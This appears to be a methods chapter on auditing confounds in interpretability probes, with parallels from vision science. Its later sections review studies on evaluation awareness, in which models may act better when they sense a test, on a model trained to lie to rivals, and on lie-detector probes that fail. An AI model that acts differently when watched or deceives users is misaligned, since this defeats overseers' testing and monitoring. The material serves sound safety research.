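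Side effects on tone matter most for the anger test. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) had Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, edit texts to increase one quality, then compared them with control texts on another. Texts edited to be more "humorous" came out more "melodramatic" and more "passive-aggressive" than the controls in every comparison, and more "offensive" in 99%. The study was designed to find failures, so these rates aren't typical, and newer models probably do better. Still, a researcher who asks for "angrier" texts should check whether they also became ruder or more dramatic.

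For the anger test, it seems best to have people rewrite only one sentence of each input. This keeps the complaint and the request word for word, while leaving enough room to express anger in different ways. A language model can draft the rewrites if people audit them.

### Three pairs and their audit

The researcher writes these pairs, changing only the middle of each message, or so she thinks.

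| Pair | Calm version | Angry version |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | My kettle stopped working after two days. I am mildly disappointed. What can you do? | My kettle stopped working after two days. I am absolutely furious. What can you do? |
| Lamp | The lamp I bought flickers now and then. I can live with it, but what are my options? | The lamp I bought has simply never worked. I am done being patient, so what are my options? |
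| Parcel | My parcel arrived a week late. I understand that delays happen. How do you handle this? | My parcel arrived a week late. I find that utterly unacceptable. How do you handle this? |

The audit starts with blind labelling. She mixes the six messages with others and gives them to readers who don't know what she edited or why. Each reader sees only one version of a pair, because seeing both would reveal the edit. They rate the anger and every listed correlate from 1 to 5. Suppose five readers rate each version, with these averages:

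| Pair | Anger | Seriousness of the fault | Politeness | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 1.6 → 4.6 | 3.8 → 4.0 | 3.8 → 3.0 | 15 → 15 |
| Lamp | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.8 → 4.6 | 3.6 → 2.8 | 18 → 18 |
| Parcel | 1.2 → 3.8 | 2.2 → 2.4 | 4.2 → 3.2 | 16 → 16 |

The lamp pair is faulty because the edit changed what is wrong with the lamp. The original lamp flickers, but the edited one never worked, which is a good reason for a refund in any tone. Comparing word counts doesn't reveal this, since both versions have 18 words. She restores the original complaint: "The lamp I bought flickers now and then. I am done being patient, so what are my options?" She then has new readers rate the repaired version.

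The ratings show two smaller problems. Readers rated the fault slightly more serious in the angry kettle and parcel messages, although its description is identical. With five readers this could be chance, but people may also infer a worse fault from an angrier customer, and a language model might too. Readers also rated the angry message less polite in all three pairs, so discarding one pair won't help. She needs to add pairs where the customer is angry but polite, or calm but rude.

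After checking the ratings, she should count the tokens in each message with the model's own tokeniser, the program that splits text into words or pieces of words. Two messages with equal word counts can have different numbers of tokens, and an extra token shifts the last position, where she records activations, by one. If the counts differ by a token or two, she can look for a synonym. If neither side of the pairs is consistently longer, the differences will roughly cancel in the average, though they can still affect individual pairs.

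A classifier trained only on surface features can find patterns that readers miss. Suppose a researcher has written pairs that are meant to differ only in anger. She gives the classifier the length, punctuation, capital letters and average word length of each version, but not the words themselves, because a word like "furious" would identify the angry version through the very concept she meant to change. She trains it on some of the pairs and tests whether it can pick the angry version in each of the others. If it gets about half of them right, these features don't consistently reveal the edit. If it gets 80% right, at least one of them does, and she can find out which by removing them one at a time.

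This check needs more than a handful of pairs. A classifier that guessed would get 50% right on average, with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points for 16 pairs and 5 for 100. A score of 65% could easily come from guessing on 16 pairs, but on 100 it is strong evidence of a surface difference.

### Placebo edits

Even a clean pair changes some words, and language models can respond to rewording alone. A placebo edit measures this response by changing about as much text as the real edit while leaving the concept unchanged. For the kettle message, the researcher might replace "mildly disappointed" with "slightly dissatisfied".

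*Compared to What?* (2026) proposes paraphrases as a general placebo, since any prompt can be reworded. It also reports results from running the model again on the same prompt. A targeted edit should probably have a larger effect than rerunning does. If the true refund rate is 20%, the difference between two batches of 100 replies to the same message has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points.

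Resending the same message normally gives the same decoded value, so only placebo edits, which change the wording but not the anger, can provide a baseline. If placebo edits typically move the value by 0.2 in either direction, an increase of 2 after the angry rewrite is large. If they typically move it by 1.5, the direction responds to nearly any change of wording.

Placebo edits also need checking. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses four kinds of neutral swaps to measure how often a model changes its answer when the wording changes at all. It swaps reporting verbs ("said" for "stated"), days of the week, time expressions ("later" for "afterwards") and numbers ("two" for "three"). Number swaps would be risky in customer messages. Changing the number in "My kettle stopped working after three days" is probably harmless, but changing "29 days" to "31 days" could take a customer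 past a refund deadline.

### Two recipes from 2026

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, publish the instructions they gave a language-model agent for building a concept direction. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word carrying the concept. For gender, one pair is "The doctor said she would call back" and "The doctor said he would call back". This pair holds occupation fixed, so it suits measuring gender's direct effect. The instructions specify short, natural sentences that vary in grammar, profession and subject, so that the direction doesn't depend on one type of sentence. The agent then records the activations at the word that differs and takes the mean difference between the paired sentences.

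The instructions don't include an audit. They also tell the agent to record activations at the swapped word, where "she" and "he" differ in spelling as well as gender. Averaging over 25 pairs won't remove that difference if all of them use the same two words. Recording at a later word, such as "back", would avoid much of the problem because that word is the same in both versions.

Two of the paper's results suggest the method works reasonably well anyway. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested directions for ten concepts on "hard negatives", texts on a related topic that avoid the concept itself, such as code that handles data without mentioning the JSON format. A text with the concept scored higher than one without it 89% of the time overall, and 86% when the text without it was a hard negative. For a language model trained to answer questions about activations, the figure fell from 88% to 76%.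 But each concept had only two to eight hard negatives.

The other result concerns models fine-tuned to assume that the user is a man or a woman. The gender direction identified the assumed gender with 94% accuracy from activations at words like "I" and "my", so it must encode more than the spelling of "she" and "he".

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They took 16 matched pairs from work by Hua and colleagues. The pair they print contrasts "You are talking to a real user:" with "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They argue that because the pairs match in style, length and topic, the direction is unlikely to capture unrelated features.

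Heidari and colleagues report no test of this claim against any specific correlate, but they did run two other checks. Random directions failed to separate benchmark questions from real users' prompts, while their own direction ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer of each of six models. Their direction also worked on prompts unrelated to the 16 pairs. This shows that the direction carries some information about where a prompt came from. But the benchmark questions and users' prompts also differ in topic, style and length, as they acknowledge, so a direction that tracked one of those differences could pass both checks.

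Both versions of the printed pair have seven words, so the pair would pass a length check. But a reader asked what else changes along with the concept would probably notice that the pair also replaces a human with an AI. Comparing "a human evaluator" with "an AI evaluator" would show how strongly the direction responds to that change alone.

When Heidari and colleagues averaged the decoded value over all the words of a prompt, the middle and late layers of Nemotron3-49B, one of the six models, still separated one benchmark from users' prompts, but put each on the wrong side. A cut-off set using two other benchmarks also gave below-chance accuracy there. This is a reason to doubt that the direction encodes only whether the model is being tested, because all the benchmarks should then have fallen on the same side.

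## When the concept cannot be changed alone

Suppose the researcher tests another concept, the number of complaints in a message. One customer makes two complaints of 20 words each, 40 words in all. If the researcher edits the message to contain four complaints, she must make it longer, use fewer words for each complaint, or both. Better wording can't avoid this, because the total word count is always the number of complaints times their average length.

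Vision researchers, who also work mainly by changing the input, have long had this problem with pictures of dots. They had a less obvious problem with striped patterns, where a part of the picture that never changed produced a misleading signal.

### Eight dots and sixteen dots

Increasing the number of dots in a picture from 8 to 16 doubles their total area if each dot stays the same size, and halves the average dot's area if the total stays the same. It also doubles either the field, which is the area over which the dots are scattered, or the density of the dots, unless the change is split between the two. *Significant Inter-Test Reliability across Approximate Number System Assessments* gives the general rule that each property of the whole array equals the corresponding property of a single item multiplied by the number of items.

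The dots' outlines add another constraint. The next table shows what happens to eight equal dots of 200 pixels each when their number doubles.

| Property held constant | Area of each dot | Total area | Total perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of each dot | 200 → 200 | 1,600 → 3,200 | Doubles |
| Total area | 200 → 100 | 1,600 → 1,600 | Rises by 41% |
| Total perimeter | 200 → 50 | 1,600 → 800 | Unchanged |

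No single picture can control every property other than number, so *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) recommends controlling a different property in each set of pictures. If an animal responds equally well in every set, Nieder concludes that it responds to number.

In *Archerfish number discrimination*, Potrich, Zanon and colleagues (2022) applied this method to a fish that hunts by spitting water at its prey and can learn to spit at pictures. They trained eight fish to choose between three and six dots, rewarding half of them for three and half for six. Depending on the set, the two pictures had dots of equal radius, equal total area or equal total perimeter. The pictures also matched in either the overall extent of the group or the distances between dots. By the end of training, the fish chose correctly 82% of the time.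 With new pairs, such as five and eight dots, they chose the smaller or larger group, as trained, 74% of the time.

In every set, between one and three of the other properties still rose with number. Potrich and colleagues therefore checked whether the fish did better when more properties rose, and found no reliable difference. In the tests, the fish were correct 71% of the time when all dots had the same radius and 81% when the total area was equal. This difference could be chance, but if the fish relied on total area, we would expect the opposite, because total area rises with number only in the first case.

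A fish could use a different property in each set. It would need several rules and a way to tell which one applied, because the picture with more dots sometimes had the smaller total area. This seems far-fetched for a fish, but less so for a large neural network, which can combine many properties of its input. Separate sets are therefore weaker evidence about a network than about a fish.

### Varying number, size and spacing independently

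Another design looks for properties of the dots that can vary independently of number. It defines "size" as the area of one dot multiplied by the total area, and "spacing" as the field area multiplied by the field area per dot, which is called sparsity. On a logarithmic scale, these products become sums:

log(size) = log(individual area) + log(total area)

log(spacing) = log(field area) + log(sparsity)

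With n dots of area a, the total area is na, so size is na². If n doubles while size stays constant, a² must halve, so the area of each dot falls by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, and the total area rises by the same factor. For example, eight dots of 200 pixels become 16 dots of about 141 pixels, and the total area goes from 1,600 to about 2,263. Likewise, if spacing stays constant, the field area rises by a factor of √2 and the sparsity falls by the same factor.

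The same method works for complaints. The researcher would replace two complaints of 20 words each with four of about 14 words each, so the message grows from 40 to about 57 words. For each number of complaints, she would also write messages with longer and shorter ones.

The correlates remain even when size is held constant. The design works because it varies number, size and spacing independently, and each correlate predicts a different pattern of responses. The table shows these patterns for a response that rises by 1 whenever the property it follows doubles.

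| Property the response follows | Number doubles | Size doubles | Spacing doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Area of each dot | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total area | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total perimeter | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Field area | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sparsity | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In *A neural basis for the visual sense of number and its development*, Park (2017) used this design with 47 children aged 3 to 10 and 40 college students. Scalp electrodes recorded evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to a stimulus. Each trial showed 40 dot arrays in five seconds. In some trials, the number of dots rose and fell once per second between 8 and 32, while size and spacing changed at random. In others, size or spacing followed this rhythm instead. In the rest, all three changed at random. If a once-per-second brain response is stronger than in the random trials, it must come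 from the property with that rhythm, or from something tied to it.

In adults, the once-per-second response was stronger in number trials than in any other kind, at the middle of the back of the head and on the right. The responses to size and spacing did not differ reliably from those in random trials. Setting aside overall differences between people, the kind of trial explained 19% of the variation at the middle site and 30% at the right one. In children, the kind of trial explained 20% of the variation on the right, again because of the response to number, but made no reliable difference in the middle.

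These results count against each of the simpler explanations. If the brain response followed total area, size should have affected it as strongly as number did. A response to total perimeter is harder to exclude because it predicts a size effect only a third as large as the number effect, and noise can hide a small effect more easily.

Park also reports that sensitivity to number increases with age, but this depends on how one treats the baseline. The response to number stayed about the same from age 3 to 10, while the responses in the other three kinds of trial fell, so the gap widened. At age 3, the predicted responses to number and to random changes overlapped almost completely, though only six of the children were under 5.

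Participants in this experiment only had to say whether two coloured faces, shown before and after the dots, had the same colour. They never judged the number of dots, so the study resembles a test of the decoded value without a test of behaviour. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* applies the design to behaviour by asking people and neural networks which of two images has more dots. A regression then estimates how much their choices depend on number, size and spacing.

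### What the dot design cannot separate

The design can exclude single properties, but not every combination of them. For example, a response could rise by 1 when the total area doubles and fall by 1 when the area of each dot doubles. Number is total area divided by dot area, so this response would rise by 1 whenever number doubles, and size and spacing would have no effect on it. Enough different edits could separate the effects of anger and swearing, but no set of pictures can distinguish this combination from a response to number. It is debatable whether the two differ at all, since a brain that divides total area by dot area has in effect calculated the number.

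A more serious limitation is that the three axes cover only properties that depend on the number of dots, their radius and the radius of the field. Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, found a correlate of number outside this list. We can build any image by adding up striped patterns of different widths and orientations, and the image's aggregate Fourier power measures their total strength. Larger dots shift the power towards wider stripes and concentrate it there, but neither dot size nor spacing changes the total much. At a fixed contrast, the total grows roughly as the number of dots to the power 0.47, so doubling the number raises it by about 39%.

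Paul and colleagues then compared how well number and Fourier power predicted people's brain activity. Fourier power explained about half a percentage point more of the variation in responses in early visual areas, and number explained about one percentage point more in association areas, which process visual information later. Both differences were small but statistically reliable. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2025) also reports that number fits the early responses slightly less well than Fourier power. Since the electrodes in Park's experiment were above early visual areas, the response to number may well have been a response to Fourier power.

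Changing the contrast between the dots and the background could separate number from Fourier power. Fourier power rises in proportion to the contrast, while the number of dots people perceive stays about the same until the dots become hard to see. When bars join pairs of dots, people see fewer dots, although the joined pairs have more Fourier power than the dots alone. Perceived number therefore can't simply be a readout of Fourier power.

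A simple network can produce what looks like a response to number even though no part of it counts dots. Park, Huber and Serences (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, built an untrained network from contrast filters of six sizes. The filters' combined response followed total area. When the network also divided each filter's response by the activity around it, the effect of number became about nine times the effect of size and 18 times the effect of spacing.

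### A signal from the edge of the window

Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. Those with the same preference sit together in columns less than a millimetre wide. Functional MRI usually averages activity over blocks two or three millimetres across, called voxels, so each voxel should contain neurons with every preference. Even so, two groups decoded the angle of a striped pattern from such recordings in 2005, as *Framing orientation selectivity* (de Lange and Ekman, 2018) recounts.

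In *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018) traced much of this signal to the window in which the stripes appeared. Experimenters often show stripes inside a ring. At the top of the ring, the edge of the window is horizontal, so vertical stripes stop at it while horizontal stripes run alongside it. Cutting off a striped pattern adds other orientations and stripe widths near the edge, and the mixture depends on the angle between the stripes and the edge. A group of neurons whose view includes the edge can therefore respond differently to vertical and horizontal stripes, even if the group as a whole has no preferred angle.

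Roth and colleagues first simulated this with a model of the visual cortex. They added up the model's responses across all orientations, so that the total had no built-in preference. The total was still higher for stripes that pointed towards the centre of the ring, which were vertical at the top and bottom and horizontal at the sides.

They then changed the window, overlaying the stripes with either concentric rings, whose edges run around the centre, or wedges, whose edges run outwards from it. In recordings from 13 people, the measured preferences turned by 90 degrees, as the model had predicted. A decoder trained with one window and tested with the other scored below chance. Once the researchers shifted the labels by 90 degrees, it did almost as well as a decoder trained and tested with the same window. The effect remained when they softened the edges into gradual changes of contrast,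 and also when they used voxels of about a millimetre.

The model predicted the preferences of individual voxels less well, with correlations of only 0.26 and 0.20 between predicted and measured preferences. Measurement noise probably explains part of the gap, but de Lange and Ekman point out that other sources of orientation information may also contribute.

An ordinary audit of the stripes would have missed this problem, because each experiment used the same window for every orientation. The window's effect on the image still varied with the orientation of the stripes. Text can have the same problem. Suppose every test message ends with "Thank you so much for your help." This is polite after a calm complaint but may sound sarcastic after an angry one. The researcher could compare the two versions word by word and find nothing wrong with the ending. To detect the problem, she would have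 to change the ending and see whether her results changed too.

### Subtracting the effect of the window

In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022), two of the same researchers tested whether any orientation signal remains after accounting for the window. They used recordings from eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Each photograph contains many orientations, so they calculated the contents of each image and adjusted for the window statistically.

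They fitted two models to every voxel. The smaller one, with 8 parameters, used the position and width of the stripes in the image but gave every orientation equal weight, so any apparent orientation preference had to come from effects such as the window's. The larger model, with 57 parameters, could weight each orientation differently. If voxels have orientation preferences of their own, the larger model should predict new responses better.

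On average, the larger model barely outperformed the smaller one. Both explained about 3.1% of the variation in responses to new images, and the smaller model was slightly ahead for the median voxel. The larger model did relatively better in voxels with a clearer signal, which suggests that it was fitting noise in the others.

Roth and colleagues found stronger evidence by subtracting everything the smaller model could predict and fitting the larger model to what remained. The preferred orientations still varied smoothly across the visual field and mostly pointed towards the centre, almost exactly as before. When they fitted the larger model to the smaller model's predictions instead, the map of preferred orientations was random.

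This is good evidence for a coarse orientation map, though orientation seems to explain very little of the response to photographs. The evidence also depends on the smaller model capturing the whole effect of the window. A window can produce preferences that point towards the centre, so an inaccurate model might fail to remove some of them. The researchers acknowledge that the way they scale the model's responses could alter the size and extent of the window effect, but they think it is unlikely to change their main results. The two studies are compatible, because the 2018 experiments could not rule out a weaker orientation signal hidden by the window.

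### How adjustment can mislead

The researcher can adjust for correlates in the anger test too. She has readers rate the anger and rudeness of many messages, then fits a regression that predicts refunds from both. The coefficient for anger estimates its effect among equally rude messages.

Noisy ratings weaken the adjustment. Suppose refunds depend only on rudeness, so anger has no effect, and the anger and rudeness of the messages have a correlation of 0.8. If she leaves rudeness out of the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in anger appears to have 80% of the effect that the same increase in rudeness really has. Suppose she then includes rudeness ratings, but readers' errors account for a fifth of the variation in them. Anger still appears to have 33% of the effect of rudeness, even if her anger ratings are perfect. Adding more messages would make the estimate more precise but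 would not correct this error.

The order of the calculation also matters. If she first removes everything that rudeness predicts, as Roth and colleagues did with the window, she attributes whatever it shares with anger to rudeness. If only anger matters and the correlation is still 0.8, fitting anger to the remainder would recover just 36% of its effect. The procedure is therefore a cautious way to check whether any effect is left, but a poor way to measure its size. Fitting anger and rudeness together gives the right effect size on average if she measures both accurately, although the uncertainty is about 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

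### Choosing a method

The simplest approach is to hold one correlate fixed at a time. This needs few inputs and quickly exposes a response that depends on a single correlate, but it relies on the network using the same rule in every set of inputs. A network that switches between correlates, or combines several, could pass the test on every set without responding to the concept.

Varying the concept and its correlates independently is usually better when the researcher can write her own inputs. She then has to assume that her list of correlates is complete, as the case of Fourier power shows, and that their effects are additive on her chosen scale. Some combinations, such as a message with ten two-word complaints, may also be so unusual that their strangeness itself affects the network.

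The choice between these two designs can also affect the result. Park and colleagues describe experiments in which dot size had a negligible effect on brain responses when number, size and spacing all varied, but a clear effect when only size varied. They attribute the difference to the brain adjusting to the range of recent images. A language model has no such history when each message starts a new conversation, but it might show a similar effect when it receives several messages in the same conversation.

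Statistical adjustment is often the only option left when the researcher has just a log of customers' messages. It assumes that she has measured every important correlate accurately and described its effect correctly, and that the log contains enough messages in which the concept appears without the correlates, or the reverse. If nearly every angry customer in the log is also rude, she has to extrapolate from the other messages to estimate how the model treats angry customers who are polite.

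## Crossing the concept with a suspected correlate

When the researcher can write her own messages and suspects a particular correlate, she can cross it with the concept. For anger and swearing, she needs four sets of messages: angry with swearing, angry without it, calm with swearing and calm without it.

### Being tested or looking like a test

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or asking for real help. A model with this ability might behave better in safety tests than in ordinary use, so researchers in several recent studies have looked for a direction that encodes "this is an evaluation".

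Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found a direction that ranked a random test prompt above a random real one 81.6% of the time (an AUROC of 0.816, where guessing gives 0.5). Classifiers that used only prompt length or only the number of special characters reached 0.584 and 0.598, so neither explains the result by itself. But the probe also classified some real users' maths questions as tests, apparently because they resembled benchmark problems.

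Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. Many have a rigid layout that real users rarely use, such as a question followed by four lettered options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, therefore asked whether such probes respond to the context (a test or a real request) or only to the format. The study crossed context and format in four data sets.

| Format | From a test | From a user |
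|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which cover general knowledge, school science and school maths | Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for understanding conversations | Opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with a language model |

DeepSeek-V3, another language model, sorted users' requests by the kind of reasoning they needed, then rewrote only those that suited one of the three benchmarks.

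The original benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the users' messages had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and matched them with an equal number of user messages in each range, which gave 1,076 of each type. This removes length as a cue only between those two sets, because the rewritten requests were still slightly longer and the dialogue lines were shorter.

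Devbunova then recorded activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last position of each prompt and trained two probes on them. Devbunova trained a standard probe to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages, the usual comparison in this field, and another probe on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | Users' messages | Rewritten requests |
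|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Trained on all four sets | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

To find the effect of format, we change the format while keeping the context the same, and average the result over the two contexts. The effect of context is the same calculation with the roles swapped. For the standard probe:

format effect = [(98.8 − 0) + (94.5 − 0)] / 2 ≈ 97 points

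context effect = [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0 − 0)] / 2 ≈ 2 points

So the standard probe's labels depend almost entirely on format. The other layers gave similar results. A formal tone alone did not produce the effect. When DeepSeek made the users' messages formal but left them free-form, the probe labeled almost none of them as evaluations.

An error in the rewriting initially hid part of the format effect. DeepSeek sometimes filled in the answer to its own question, which a benchmark would leave blank. With these answers in place, the standard probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation". After Devbunova removed the answers, it labelled 94–95% of them "evaluation".

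The percentages may still understate what the direction encodes about context. Suppose benchmark format adds 10 to the decoded value, coming from a test adds 4, and the probe labels any text above 7 "evaluation". The benchmark questions have a value of 14, the rewritten requests 10, the dialogue lines 4 and the users' messages 0. Context never changes the label, even though it changes the decoded value 40% as much as format does. A researcher who repeats this design should therefore average the decoded values in each set as well as counting the labels.

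### Has the retrained probe learned the context?

The same calculation for the probe trained on all four sets gives the opposite result:

format effect = [(98.5 − 100) + (7.2 − 0)] / 2 ≈ 3 points

context effect = [(98.5 − 7.2) + (100 − 0)] / 2 ≈ 96 points

Devbunova concludes that once format no longer predicted the label, the probe learned to recognise the context. But the source of the text still predicted the label perfectly, because everything labelled "deployment" began as a ShareGPT message and nothing labelled "evaluation" did. The probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT, or each data set separately. Its high score doesn't rule this out, because the test items were the 20% of each pool left out of training.

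The dialogue lines make this explanation quite plausible. An opening line such as "Have you packed for the trip yet?" gives no hint that it belongs to a test, yet the probe labelled all the dialogue lines "evaluation". It may have responded to their style. Only the rewritten requests had passed through DeepSeek, so the probe could also have responded to DeepSeek's style.

Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests. Neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". These prompts are free-form, like the dialogue lines, but come from sources outside the probes' training data. The result counts against the idea that the retrained probe detects tests in general, although a harmful request may look like something a real user would send.

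New inputs could separate the two explanations.

| New inputs | If the probe tracks context | If it recognises its training sources |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form items from several other tests | "Evaluation" | No consistent label |
| Messages from several other collections of user chats | "Deployment" | No consistent label |
| ShareGPT messages presented as items in a test | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" |
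| MuTual lines from a user who wants help replying to a friend | "Deployment" | "Evaluation" |

Several new sources are better than one, because a single source might happen to resemble something in the training data. Putting the same source in both contexts is a more direct test. Heidari and colleagues' 16 prompt pairs do this, since both versions of a pair contain the same task and only the framing changes. But the framing must appear in words, so a probe might respond to "benchmark" or "test" wherever they occur. It would be best to use both methods and also pass the original benchmark questions through DeepSeek.

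Even a probe that passed all these checks might have found a copy of the concept that the model doesn't use. Devbunova's study tests what the directions track, but it didn't measure behaviour, so it doesn't test whether the model uses them.

### Adding behaviour to the same design

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to measure how well a range of models could tell tests from real requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts, which is no better than guessing. The best result in 32 runs was 0.622. Llama's judgements followed the format, much as the standard probe's did, so the model and the probe respond to the same correlate of the concept.

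The comparison with the retrained probe is harder to interpret. The probe separated the two contexts almost perfectly, although the same model's judgements were at chance. Perhaps the model encodes the context but doesn't use it to answer the question. Or perhaps the probe distinguishes the data sets rather than the contexts, in which case we have no reason to expect the model's judgements to agree with it.

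Asking a model whether a prompt is a test also changes the prompt. Nayan and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, in which they gave 35 models harmful requests and counted how often the models complied. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because compliance fell under both framings, the drop under the test framing is weak evidence that the models behave better because they believe they are being tested. Both framings might, for example, make the request seem more serious.

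Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained the language model Qwen3.5-27B to put "§" in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, which gave them a behaviour that was easier to measure. They could then present prompts from the same source in two contexts, either telling the model that it was being tested or leaving this open.

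| Source of the prompts | "§" when the context was open | "§" when told it was a test |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat, a collection of real users' chats | 14.8% | 62.1% |

The symbol depends on the stated context, not only on the source. But when the context was left open, the model gave the symbol for nearly all MMLU questions and very few HarmBench prompts, although both come from tests. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to MMLU questions looking like typical exam questions.

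The table also shows how an average effect can mislead. Being told about a test raised the rate by 47 points for real users' chats but by 0.2 for MMLU, where the rate had no room to rise, so the average of 24 points doesn't describe the effect on either.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, but none of the ten linear probes they tested did so reliably. The probes came from the original model, before it learned to use the symbol, and the extra training may have changed how the model encodes evaluations. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a direction that separates test prompts from real ones also predicts what a model does with them.

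### Setting two cues against each other

In two of Devbunova's four sets, format and context point to opposite answers. The dialogue lines come from a test but don't look like one, and the rewritten requests look like a test but come from users. Researchers call these cue-conflict inputs. Comparing the two sets shows which cue has the larger effect, because the difference between them always equals the context effect minus the format effect. This difference is 0 − 94.5 = −94.5 points for the standard probe, so format has the larger effect, and 100 − 7.2 = 92.8 points for the retrained probe, so context does.

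This needs only half as many inputs as the full design but gives less information, because a difference of 10 points could mean that context adds 10 and format adds nothing, or that context adds 60 and format adds 50.

The method has a longer history in vision research, where image classifiers often relied on an object's texture when people relied on its shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) studied such preferences in *What shapes feature representations?* by training networks on artificial data. Some of their images showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, so the shape and texture came from different letters.

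In another experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network had to predict a label. Half the list contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could extract. The other half contained a difficult feature, which required combining entries in a more complex way. The difficult feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did, then tested the network's reliance on each feature with new inputs in which the other no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature agreed with the label only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the difficult one.

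They also fitted probes to the last hidden layer. The easy feature was fairly decodable even when it had no relation to the label, whereas the difficult one was reliably decodable only when the network used it. A successful probe for an easy feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that feature. Swearing is probably easier to detect than anger, so the researcher should expect to find it in the activations whether or not it affects refunds. Results from small networks trained for one task can help the researcher choose which correlates to check, but they don't show what a large language model will do.

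Cue conflicts also expose weaknesses in probes for truthfulness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses cases where the correct answer breaks an instruction and an incorrect one follows it. For instance, if the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and says to answer in square brackets, "[11]" is wrong but follows the instruction, while "(13)" is correct but doesn't.

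In Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes usually ranked wrong answers as more truthful than right ones, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception did well on this test but ranked answers backwards in others. The researchers then trained a new probe on data that included prompts demanding false answers, so that obedience and truth were no longer correlated. It scored 1.000 on this test and on two others, one that set truth against how likely the answer was and one that set it against what a fictional character believed.

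A probe can pass such tests and still respond to something besides truth. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests. Yet its AUROC was only 0.171 when the true and false answers followed an instruction to play someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The probe must have responded to some correlate that the three tests didn't cover.

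### When the direction tracks the behaviour itself

One important correlate of a concept is the behaviour under test. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model plays a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Training rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt also assigned new letters to the two answers, so no letter always meant the same value.

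One such model, Gemma-2-9B, learned to lie to rivals every time. For allies, the true value and the rewarded answer are identical, so a probe trained on ally prompts could track either. On rival prompts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value. It ranked the prompts almost perfectly backwards, as we would expect if it tracked the rewarded answer. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt had an AUROC of 1.000.

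The better probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only have detected a copy of the value stated in the prompt. Two other models gave every rival the same answer whatever the secret value was. In those models, probes trained only on ally prompts still ranked the true values mostly correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. A researcher therefore can't know in advance which of the two properties her probe will track.

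Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, crossed the correctness of a model's answers with the model's later judgement of them, without editing any inputs. Lu sampled several answers to each question, kept one correct and one incorrect, and asked the model whether it believed each was right. The informative cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

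We can apply the effect calculation from Devbunova's design to average activations instead of percentages, which gives one direction for correctness and another for the model's judgement. Lu computed both from maths questions and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. Across four models, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement in all eight tests, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction ranked answers the wrong way round in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44.

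Unlike Devbunova's main comparison, Lu's study tests directions on a new source. It covers only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and on which the model was confident in its judgement. It also shows only that the activations predict the judgement, not that they cause it.

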